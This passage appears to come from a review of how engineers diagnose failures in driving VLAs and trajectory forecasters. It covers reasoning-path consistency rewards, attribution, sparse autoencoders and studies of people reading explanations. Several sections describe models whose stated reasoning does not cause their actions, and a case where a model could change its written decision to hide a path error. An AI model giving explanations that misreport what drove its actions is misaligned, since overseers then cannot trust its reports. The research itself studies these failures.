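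Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan paths for scenes with a change described in the prompt, such as a light turning red. ORION left its path essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive, another driving VLA, did so in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases. The images still showed the original scene, so the models had to follow the prompt even where it contradicted the images. The test therefore measures how well a model follows a hypothetical instruction, which may differ from how much it uses its own reasoning.

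The researchers' most direct test of the reasoning covers a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's text with five alternatives that called for caution, emergency braking, rapid acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. With camera input, all five produced nearly the same path in both driving models they tested, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. With the cameras masked, OpenREAD began to follow the text. Alpamayo-1.5 did not, even when the researchers masked its motion history too.

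This is difficult to reconcile with the KAIST results, in which Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most responsive to the text's meaning. The one scene may be unusual, since an average effect of 0.6 metres could come from large changes in some scenes and none in others. The path also did not respond to the inserted text even though the model had almost no other information, so the text may not have reached the path stage properly. Manalu and colleagues checked their procedure by first reinserting each model's unedited text. Their result, from 349 events and three random seeds, deserves much more weight.

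### Checking every step of the reasoning

A model's path can match the decision stated in its text even when the reasons given for that decision are wrong. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths were often more accurate after reinforcement learning, even where an annotator judged that the quality of the text had stayed the same or declined.

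To train for better reasoning, they had a model write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, followed by a path. They then check five things:

1. The description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path also fits the justification.

Suppose a model writes "the road ahead is clear, so I will slow down" and then slows down. It passes the fourth check, because its path matches its decision, but fails the third.

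Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label a large set of examples. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict the labels, and used it as a judge during reinforcement learning. The driving model received one reward for accurate paths and another for passing the checks.

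The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany for models trained in the US. The "Reference judge" version earned rewards for reasoning similar to an expert example. The "Swap reward" version earned rewards that depended on replacing its reasoning with other reasoning.

| Training | ADE | All checks passed | Path fits decision | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
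| Reward for accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Swap reward | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Reference judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points compared with training for accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues report that it also increased ADE by about 5%, but their published errors give increases of 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% on a US test set. Pinocchio's gain over the reference judge was only about 4 points, and the reference judge did better on the two checks that concern the scene description.

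Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect how Gemini judges consistency. Even by that measure, nearly four in ten outputs still failed.

The researchers hoped that consistent reasoning would help most with rare dangers, so they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The Pinocchio model responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three and could easily be due to chance.

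Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing every check does not prove that the text caused the path. A model that acts only through its text would pass all five, assuming a perfect judge. But a model could also pass by computing its path from the images and writing an explanation to match. When used to diagnose a failure, the checks can identify text that contradicts the scene or the path, but they can't confirm that a consistent explanation is true.

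### Training the path to obey the words

Training on ordinary driving data does little to make a model use the text it writes. Each recorded scene has one path, and its text usually follows from the same scene. A model can therefore learn to produce both from the input without making the path depend on the text.

A simple remedy is to reward the model when its path matches its text. *STEER* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if both parts of the written decision match the path, and 0 otherwise. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, compares the stated manoeuvre with the curvature of the path and gives half the reward if the direction is right but the strength is wrong.

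In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewarding a model when its path agrees with its stated decision. Their model first outputs a short decision, such as "accelerate" or "turn right", and then a path. Before they added the reward, the model could output "accelerate" at a green light and then a path that barely moved, apparently because the car had been standing still until then. With reinforcement learning for good paths alone, the decision and path agreed 88.50% of the time. Adding the reward for agreement raised this to 98.80%, while the average error over five seconds rose by less than 2%, from 2.627 to 2.674 metres. A further reward for correct decisions reduced the error to 2.616 metres, slightly lower than before either reward was added, with almost the same agreement.

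A model can make its written decision and its path agree by changing either one. At the green light, it could also have resolved the conflict by writing "stay stopped", which would have matched the path and hidden the mistake. Zheng and colleagues discourage this by applying the agreement reward only to the path and using a separate reward to score the decision against what the expert driver did. But 98.80% agreement doesn't show that changing the decision would change the path.

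Rewarding a model for matching its reasoning to its actions may also have side effects. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with such a reward, scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the questions in CausalDriveBench than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent. They suspect the reward lowered the score, perhaps by discouraging explanations that do not fit ordinary driving. This is a guess based on three models with different training, and they did not retrain Alpamayo-1.5 without the reward.

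*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) trains a model to make its path depend on its decision. The model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. The training data include a different path for each decision that would be safe and legal in a scene. If the human driver kept going but could also have stopped, a program uses the driver's route but changes the timing so that the car stops. The model sees the same scene with several correct paths, and only the decision determines which one it should produce.

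In simulated driving, the stated decision and the path disagreed in only 1.8% of frames. The planner also receives other information about the scene, so it has learned to follow the stated decision but isn't guaranteed to. This evidence covers only speed, and a model that follows "slow down" might not follow "turn left".

Developers could try the same method on a forecaster. To teach it "SlowDown", they could change the timing of another car's recorded path, as Zhang and colleagues do. "TurnLeft" would be harder, because a recording of a car going straight doesn't show how it would have turned, so they would have to construct a plausible turn from the map. If the training worked, a wrong "TurnLeft" would at least have helped cause the wrong path, and engineers could then investigate why the model had predicted it.

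## What can engineers learn from a model with no readable description?

Engineers can learn something about an end-to-end model's failure from each of its inputs, its outputs and all the numbers inside it. Still, many people consider such models hard to diagnose. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that the lack of intermediate outputs makes it difficult to identify where errors come from.

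### Labelling the predicted path

The simplest method uses only the model's output. Kuo and colleagues' filters turn a recorded path into tokens, and the same rules work on a predicted path. By running them on both, an engineer can learn that the model predicted TurnLeft when the recorded path was LaneKeep, even if the model produces no description.

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, give thresholds that would suit this purpose, although they wrote them to study the inside of forecasters:

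- Direction is the sum of all changes in heading. Below 15 degrees, the path counts as straight, and above that as left or right.
- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h and high above that.
- For acceleration, they divide the distance covered by the distance the road user would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 means decelerating, and above 1.1 accelerating.

These rules distinguish the two forecasts in the first section that had the same ADE and FDE. The forecast with the mistaken left turn changes heading by about 39 degrees. The braking forecast stays straight but covers 7 metres instead of 15, a ratio of 0.47.

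Labels are more useful in bulk. Here are invented counts for 10,000 forecasts, using the model's most likely path for each:

| Recorded path | Predicted left | Predicted straight | Predicted right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Straight | 240 | 7,560 | 200 |
| Right | 10 | 150 | 840 |

The car turned left in 800 of the 1,050 cases (76%) where this model predicted a left turn. Engineers can compute this kind of precision for any forecaster, though Kuo and colleagues did not report it for the words in their model's descriptions.

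The labels are imperfect. Total heading changes of 14 and 16 degrees get different labels, and a bend in the lane can count as a turn, which can also happen with the 2021 filters.

For the one failure that Kuo and colleagues present, a label on the predicted path would almost certainly have been the same word as the description, "TurnLeft". An engineer would therefore have learned nothing new from the description about which manoeuvre the model had confused with which.

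A label added to a finished path doesn't show what the model relied on. If the forecast covers two cars, a rule can detect that one gives way to the other, but the model may have predicted the slowdown only because cars usually slow down there. Changing the label also doesn't change the forecast, whereas in Kuo and colleagues' forecaster an engineer can replace a word in the description and run the decoder again.

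### Grouping failures

In the table above, the model wrongly predicted a left turn for 240 cars that went straight. The next step is to find out where this happens. Suppose that 500 of the 8,000 cars that went straight were in shared lanes, which also allow left turns, and that 150 of the mistakes involved these cars. The error rate is then 30% in shared lanes and 1.2% elsewhere (90 of 7,500). Although some mistakes in shared lanes are unavoidable, "cars going straight from shared lanes" is a much better search term for new recordings than "TurnLeft".

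This works only if someone thinks to split the scenes by lane type. Engineers can instead group scenes by the model's internal features, hoping that similar failures lie close together. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) found in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* that they often do not. They ranked scenes by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard method that here does little more than extend past motion in a straight line. The scenes that were hard for the filter were scattered among easy ones in the feature space of a trained pedestrian forecaster. For example, one hard scene lay close to easy scenes although it had more in common with another hard scene, in which groups of pedestrians followed other groups. The forecaster predicted a wrong path for the first scene, similar to the paths it predicted for the easy scenes.

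An engineer who looks up the nearest neighbours of a failure may find only ordinary scenes, which suggests that the model missed whatever makes the failed scene unusual.

The researchers then added a term to the training loss that pulls scenes of similar difficulty together. The table gives best-of-N final errors in metres on nuScenes and ETH-UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings. It also includes a version trained more often on hard scenes.

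| Training | ETH-UCY, all | ETH-UCY, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Hard scenes used more often | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Similar difficulty pulled together | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The new term reduced the error on the hardest 1% of scenes by 18% and 17% without increasing the average error, which fits the diagnosis that easy scenes had outweighed hard ones in training. Repeating hard scenes made the forecasts worse, even on hard scenes, and the researchers attribute this to overfitting. Knowing which scenes are hard is evidently not enough if engineers have too few different examples of them.

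Scenes that are hard for a Kalman filter are not always hard for the model. On ETH-UCY, the standard model's final error was lower on the 1% of scenes hardest for the filter (0.87 metres) than on the hardest 2% (1.13 metres). Engineers looking for a model's failures should therefore rank scenes by the model's own error. They should also expect some failures that no grouping of scenes will explain, such as one in the same study where a pedestrian suddenly turned back.

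### Removing parts of the input

An engineer can test whether a forecast depends on a particular road user by deleting that road user from the input and running the model again. This substitution test at the input works on any forecaster.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), also led by Makansi, used Shapley values to calculate how much each neighbour and the road user's own past contributed to a forecast's accuracy. Here the values divide credit among inputs instead of corrections. To remove a neighbour, the study cut its connection to the road user whose path the model was predicting. The table shows the best-of-N errors (average / final) of Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, with all neighbours and with none. Units differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

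| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Stanford Drone (campus traffic) | 1.35 / 2.05 | 1.35 / 2.07 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.77 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 / 5.31 | 6.62 / 8.98 |

On the three standard datasets, removing every neighbour hardly changed the errors. In basketball, where players constantly react to one another, removing them increased the average error by 36% and the final error by 69%.

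The researchers conclude that the models cannot reason about interactions on the standard datasets. The averages alone don't fully support this. If removing a neighbour added a metre to the error in only one scene out of a hundred, the average would rise by just a centimetre. But the researchers also inserted road users from other times or scenes, and these contributed about as much as the real neighbours did, which supports their conclusion.

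This diagnosis is useful even though the models output no words. The same architecture learned to use neighbours when it trained on basketball, so the standard recordings are a more likely cause than the architecture, and the remedy would be recordings with more interactions. A model that outputs descriptions could have the same problem. If trained on the standard datasets, it could learn to output "Yield Agent#2" in the right places while agent 2 had almost no effect on the predicted path. Engineers could not detect this by reading the description, so they would need to delete agent 2 and check whether the path changes.

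A contribution near zero does not prove that the neighbour had no influence on the real person. Makansi and colleagues point out that it indicates a fault in the model only if there is independent evidence of an influence, such as one pedestrian stepping aside for another in the recording.

Some inputs, such as a single point on a lane, are awkward to delete. Engineers can instead use integrated gradients, which moves the input gradually from a neutral value to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) adapts this method to trajectory forecasting because earlier work had mostly dealt with classifiers.

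### Camera regions and risky plans

Planners that use camera images have far more inputs to remove. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for those that mattered most to the planned path. They scored a set of regions S as

F(S) = −λ₁ · distance(path from S alone, original path) + λ₂ · distance(path without S, original path)

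where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A high score means that the regions in S are nearly enough to produce the path and that the path changes without them. The method first ranks large groups of neighbouring regions and then the regions inside each group, which saves many runs of the planner.

The researchers expected plans to be riskier when they depend on a small part of the images, so they reduced each map to three numbers: how concentrated it is overall, how spread out it is within each camera's image, and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. They tested whether these numbers could predict errors in three planners (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD) on nuScenes.

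A score combining all three numbers had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the path's average error for each planner. For collisions, where the planned path overlapped a recorded obstacle, the score's AUROC was about 0.77, meaning it ranked a colliding plan as riskier than a non-colliding one about 77% of the time. The results were almost the same on scenes that the researchers had not used to fit the score. Simple measures of how many objects were visible and where they were did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.64.

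On the unseen scenes, flagging the riskiest 10% of plans found 40% to 42% of the plans with the largest errors, about four times as many as random selection would find. This flagging works without knowing what happened next, unlike a comparison with a reference description, so it could direct engineers to doubtful plans in unlabelled recordings.

The method is weak as an explanation of a single failure. A correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation in error unexplained, and the most informative of the three numbers was different for GenAD than for the other two planners. An engineer who learns that a plan depends heavily on one camera still has to work out whether this dependence was a mistake. The method also takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, depending on the planner, which is roughly 5 to 35 hours of computing for 100 failures.

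Developers can also try to make such maps clearer during training. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a loss term that favours internal feature maps responding to different parts of the image, and they report fewer traffic violations in simulation. These maps show where in the image a model detected something, but that may not be enough to tell what it detected.

### Reading the features inside the network

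A sparse autoencoder can sometimes show what the model found. Inside a network, a scene is a long list of numbers, and each number usually takes part in representing several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the list from a few of them at a time:

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Here x is the original list, each column of D is a pattern, usually called a feature, and z contains the strength of each feature. Training minimizes the difference between x and Dz. A common way to keep z sparse is to retain only its k largest entries. People then try to name each feature by looking at the scenes where it is strongest.

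Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to GTRS and iPAD, two end-to-end planners that score many candidate paths for their own car and choose the best. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage. The version they chose for GTRS has 256 features, up to 64 of which can be active for a path. GTRS is particularly suitable because it separately scores progress, collisions, traffic lights and several other aspects of driving.

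Several features were active when there was a car ahead. To find out which scores depended on them, the researchers estimated each feature's influence from gradients, then set the features with the largest estimates to their average values and measured how the scores changed. The "car ahead" features influenced all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers think that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light, and that GTRS therefore learned to use the car as a clue.

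Changing a feature changed the score, so the measured influence is causal, but the explanation for it is only plausible. One way to check the explanation would be to collect scenes with a car close ahead but no traffic light, and scenes with a light but no car. The same recordings might also correct the fault, so engineers can use this finding to make a fairly specific request for data.

The method's weak point is the names given to features. Motzkus and Bernhard say that some features may not match a clear concept, and that the image maps they use as supporting evidence can mislead. A feature may respond to lighting or to the layout of the whole scene, and a highlighted patch cannot show this.

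iPAD reports that removing the rear camera did not change the features at all. Developers could leave the camera out or change the training so that the planner uses it. A predicted description would probably not reveal an unused camera, because it describes the expected future, not the inputs used to predict it.

### The gains and costs of suppressing features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by permanently setting three features to zero. The table gives GTRS's overall driving score, which combines safety, rule-following and progress. Higher scores are better.

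| Version of GTRS | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.524 |
| With the chosen autoencoder | 0.497 |
| With the chosen autoencoder, three features suppressed | 0.593 |
| With the worst autoencoder tested | 0.080 |
| With the best-scoring autoencoder tested | 0.552 |

Inserting the chosen autoencoder lowered the planner's score by 0.027 points because it did not rebuild the internal numbers perfectly. Suppressing the three features then raised the score to 0.069 points above the original planner's, with no retraining. The car stayed within the drivable area more often (0.875 against 0.746) and had fewer collisions, but it made slower progress (0.538 against 0.638).

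It is less clear that understanding the features produced the gain. The researchers chose one feature because it lowered several scores, and the other two because they were influential and closely related to it. They do not say what any of the three represents. The traffic-light score, where they had found the questionable link to the car ahead, rose only from 0.9987 to 0.9989.

The best-scoring autoencoder, which has 1,024 features, also raised the driving score by 0.028 points with no features suppressed, so small disturbances at this point in the network can evidently help by themselves. The paper does not include a comparison with three randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right ones.

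### Changing a forecast from inside

GTRS and iPAD plan for their own car, while Taş and Wagner studied forecasting models. They tested whether their labels for direction, speed and acceleration correspond to anything inside the network by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a label from the network's internal numbers. On Waymo data, a probe identified the speed class correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "low".

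A probe can show that the information is present in the network, but not that the forecast uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers compared the network's internal numbers for fast and slow road users and found the main direction in which they differed. They then added this direction, which they call a control vector, to the internal numbers while the network was making a forecast. Adding more of it raised the predicted speeds proportionally.

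To test whether the speed vector could correct a systematic error, the researchers altered the recorded futures so that everyone drove at about half speed. The forecaster's best-of-six average error on these scenes was 3.27 metres. Applying the vector at a strength that roughly halves the predicted speed reduced the error by 64%, to 1.17 metres. This is similar to correcting "MoveFast" to "MoveSlow" in a model with descriptions. As in that case, the researchers already knew the right correction, although strengths that were somewhat too small or too large also cut the error to 1.7 or 1.8 metres.

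Direction was harder to control. In their example, the researchers pushed the forecast for a left-turning car strongly to the right, and the forecast then showed the car stopping instead of turning right. Kuo and colleagues had more success when they changed "turn left" to "turn right", though they also show only one case.

The name of a control vector can also be too narrow. The speed vector points in almost the same direction as the acceleration vector (9.5 degrees apart) and the vector that distinguishes vehicles from pedestrians (7.8 degrees). An engineer who increases "speed" therefore also makes the road user look more like an accelerating vehicle. If this improves a forecast, any of the three properties could be the reason.

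### Comparison with a predicted description

The table compares these methods with a predicted description on four practical points.

| Method | Effort per failure | Coverage | Is the finding causal? | Does it name something to collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted description | Seconds of reading, but the model needs a vocabulary and training for it | Every forecast, within the vocabulary | Only after a substitution test | A manoeuvre, sometimes another road user |
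| Label on the predicted path | Almost none | Every forecast, within the rules | No | The confused manoeuvres |
| Grouping errors | Low once the groups exist | Patterns across many failures | No | Yes, a type of scene |
| Removing inputs | From one extra run to many minutes of computing | Any input that engineers can remove or alter | Yes, for the model's use of that input | Sometimes, such as scenes with interactions |
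| Reading internal features | High at first, then low | Features that the method separates and people can name | Yes, if engineers change the feature | Only if its name is reliable |

A description is easy to read, but a label on the path is just as easy to read and doesn't require a special model. The methods that reveal what a model relied on take much more work. For a quick look at a single failure, a description that named the right cause would save an engineer a lot of time, but the twelve words in the 2021 vocabulary can rarely name it.

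Engineers need an experiment before they can trust a description as a causal explanation of a forecast, just as they do when a model has no description. The experiment is easier to set up with a description, because "LaneKeep" has an agreed meaning and engineers can replace the word in a moment. A control vector takes preparation and may change several things at once. This advantage disappears if the decoder ignores the word.

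Grouping errors is the most direct way to choose which data to collect, since each group already describes the scenes in which the model fails. A predicted description such as "TurnLeft" doesn't show whether engineers should collect more left turns or more cars going straight. Error rates by lane type can show which is needed, without access to the model's internals.

The claim that an end-to-end model offers no clear guidance is therefore too strong. Nearly all of these methods also work on a model that outputs descriptions, so a fair comparison would be between engineers who have only these methods and engineers who also have the descriptions.

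## Do people find faults better when they can read a model's intermediate output?

Even a description that influences the predicted path helps diagnosis only if engineers who read it find the fault more often or more quickly. In experiments, readable outputs have helped when people could correct them and run the system again. People who could only read an explanation often missed the fault, and in some experiments they did worse than people who had less to read.

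Readable output should help engineers find faults because it narrows the search. An engineer who sees a correct "LaneKeep" beside a bad path can start with the predicted speed instead of the manoeuvre. Readable output also gives a team shared names for faults. Two engineers might describe the same plotted path differently, but with readable output they can file 200 failures under "TurnLeft instead of LaneKeep" and pass them to the people who maintain the map. The studies below provide little evidence about the benefit of shared names because they look at individuals instead of teams.

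### Correcting readable outputs

The best example of readable outputs leading to a useful diagnosis is a study by Nushi and colleagues, in which paid workers corrected a captioning system's word lists, candidate sentences or final choice of caption. Before these corrections, people judged 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photographs satisfactory. With all three types of correction, the figure rose to 86.9%.

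The corrections also showed the designers what to change. Most mistakes in the word list were words for things not in the picture, so the first stage needed to be more cautious. The last stage often chose sentences containing words that the first stage had rated as doubtful, so Nushi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to how well a caption matches its picture. All the corrections and ratings together cost $1,850. Some findings also applied to new pictures, since captions and phrases that the workers had rejected appeared in 16.1% of the top captions for a larger set of 40,504 images.

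However, the workers did not have to find the causes of the system's failures. The researchers had already divided the system into stages and chosen which corrections to try, and they made the diagnosis by running the system again with those corrections. No comparison group tried to improve the system without readable outputs. The study therefore shows that readable outputs make this kind of diagnosis possible, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Diagnosing a forecaster this way would take even less work, because rules can supply the corrected description.

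### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw how the model calculated a price, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw the same predictions without the calculation.

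One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom, which is clearly too much. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the calculation stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual layout. The researchers attribute the difference to information overload, meaning that people who were busy with the calculation didn't notice the unusual number of bathrooms. If that is right, an engineer should look at the recorded scene before reading the model's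 description of it.

These participants were not engineers, and a list of prices per feature is more to take in than "TurnLeft". However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom test because they saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a model whose calculation they couldn't see. People who build models and have time to study them may therefore benefit from information that distracts someone making a quick judgment.

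### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

Engineers usually don't know in advance what kind of fault they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on something irrelevant, such as a tag in the corner of the image. Then 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of the participants about the possible irrelevant signals.

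Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three explanations as well: a heat map of important pixels, scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts, or the most influential training images. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
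| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody reliably rejected the faulty model without being told what to look for, and that among those who were told, only the group with named concepts did. This is encouraging for readable descriptions, which also use names. But telling that group what to look for lowered its median ratings of both the faulty and the sound model by one point, so the difference between them stayed the same. The participants may have just become more suspicious, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

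Named concepts also have to cover a fault to reveal it. In tests on hand X-rays, when "tag" was one of the concepts, the concept scores showed that a model relied on a hospital tag. When it wasn't, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ detectably from those of a sound model. Similarly, if a forecaster has no concept for an outdated map, an engineer might not be able to tell from its description that the map was the problem.

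People may also pay more attention to the final answer than to the explanation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study also led by Adebayo, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps. They firmly rejected models with scrambled weights or mislabelled training data, but their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps. When the model relied on the background of the picture, most participants noticed that the map highlighted the wrong area, but they were less decisive about rejecting it.

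Everyone in that study saw a heat map, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. The researchers also suggest that participants may have relied on the labels because they could judge dog breeds themselves. Engineers who work on driving forecasts are in a similar position, since they can see from a plot when the predicted path goes left and the recorded one goes straight.

### Mistakes in written reasoning

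Recent models often write whole paragraphs, which give readers more to check and more chances to be persuaded. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of an AI model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text, with the model's written reasoning. The researchers had inserted a mistake into the reasoning in most examples, and they asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

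| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No inserted mistake | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed about 60% of omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in six AI models' unedited reasoning. An explanation of a traffic forecast, for example, might mention the slow car ahead but leave out the roadworks.

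False alarms matter too when mistakes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 explanations omit something important. At the rates in the table, readers would flag about 4 of those 10 and about 14 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of their flags would be correct.

Confident words such as "clearly" reduced the odds that participants reported an error by about 39%, which would lower a 67% chance to about 55%. Participants who agreed with the model's judgment also reported fewer errors, although this could partly be because noticing an error made them disagree.

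Unlike these readers, an engineer examining a failed forecast already knows that the result was wrong. That should make them more critical of the explanation, but they could still accept a plausible account of the wrong cause. Park and colleagues also showed reasoning to everyone, so they didn't test whether seeing it improves people's judgment.

Length is a problem even for people used to such text. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example and work out their causes. Several called the text too long and repetitive, and four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to the statements they were based on. Tracing them is especially hard when a model revises earlier statements as it writes.

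The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits the text into steps, links each step to those it depends on, and flags likely errors. In their example, a model wrongly states that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is correct, and the links trace the wrong answer back to the date. In interviews, 16 participants found the tool more helpful than plain text. However, the links show how the statements depend on one another in the text, which may differ from how the model reached its answer.

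Text that helps a model may be hard for people to interpret. *Position* (2025) argues against treating a model's reasoning text as a record of thought. It reports on studies in which people rated long reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 as the least interpretable, although training another model on it improved that model's accuracy the most. Developers who choose a style of reasoning for its effect on accuracy could therefore make faults harder for people to find.

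### Explanations in a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) provides the most relevant evidence from driving. It describes road tests of CW-Net, a driving model that displays scores for named concepts. In one test the car stopped, and the safety driver, who takes over if the car does something unsafe, thought it had stopped because of a pickup and drop-off zone. The display suggested that it had stopped because parked vehicles were close. When the driver restarted self-driving away from those vehicles, the score for "close" fell and the car moved off.

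This is a good result for readable concepts, because the explanation corrected a mistaken belief and the driver could test the new one straight away. After another test, the driver responded to the explanation by switching on self-driving at a lower speed. But the paper presents three notable situations with an experienced driver, so we can't tell from them how often the explanations would have been misleading.

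An online study replayed the same events to more people. Those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's first idea than a control group did. This shows that explanations change what people believe, but a wrong explanation might have persuaded them just as well.

Other driving research studies people's attitudes. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), for instance, examines how mistaken explanations affect comfort, satisfaction and willingness to rely on a self-driving car. A passenger's trust in an explanation is poor evidence of whether an engineer could use it to find a fault.

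### What a useful diagnosis should achieve

Two position papers from 2026 propose stricter standards. One, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), argues that researchers should judge an explanation by what people do with it, and that it counts only if it leads to a decision someone "would not have" made otherwise. The paper rates these decisions by how concrete and how well tested they are.

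Kuo and colleagues suggest collecting "more targeted" examples, but this is vague, and they did not test whether the description helps people decide what to collect. A more concrete request would be "Record 500 cars going straight from lanes that also allow left turns." Even that request would not show that the description helped if people would have made it after seeing only the plotted path.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare explanations with ordinary methods, and not only with other explanations. When explanations are meant to improve people's work, they call for experiments with those people, because earlier studies found no reliable improvement.

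Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require an explanation of a model to be falsifiable, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict new failures. In one of their examples, a translation system makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. An internal feature that seems to respond to the word "doctor" may instead respond to male people. If every doctor in the data is a man, both explanations fit equally well, and researchers need new sentences to tell which is right.

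The same problem could arise with a forecaster. Suppose that all the failures with a wrong "TurnLeft" involve slow cars in shared lanes, which allow both left turns and driving straight on. The model may be relying on the lane or on the low speed, and the wrong label alone doesn't tell an engineer where to expect the next failure. The engineer can separate the two explanations by testing fast cars in shared lanes and slow cars in lanes that only go straight. If the model wrongly predicts a left turn for 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the lane is the better explanation, and the engineer can expect more failures in other shared lanes.

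Lee and colleagues rate concept bottlenecks as possible to prove wrong and perhaps reproducible, but not predictive. They give a single rating to the whole family of methods, so the rating is more a judgment than a finding. Engineers could still use descriptions to help make predictions, for example by sorting failures into groups.

### The missing experiment with engineers

A limited search of arXiv found no study that compares engineers debugging a forecaster that outputs descriptions with engineers debugging an end-to-end one. Such a study would not need new methods, because *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) already proposes a shared collection of deliberately flawed datasets and models for testing whether explanations help.

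Researchers could train both kinds of forecaster on the same recordings, plant the same faults in them, and select scenes where both predict similar wrong paths. They would then assign engineers to one model or the other at random. Everyone should have the recordings, plots, rule-based labels and tools for removing inputs. Otherwise the study would compare descriptions with almost nothing. The planted faults could include:

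- a map that wrongly marks a lane as left-turn only
- a tracker that places cars half a metre too far left
- training data without cars that go straight on from shared lanes
- a programming error that discards a correct forecast

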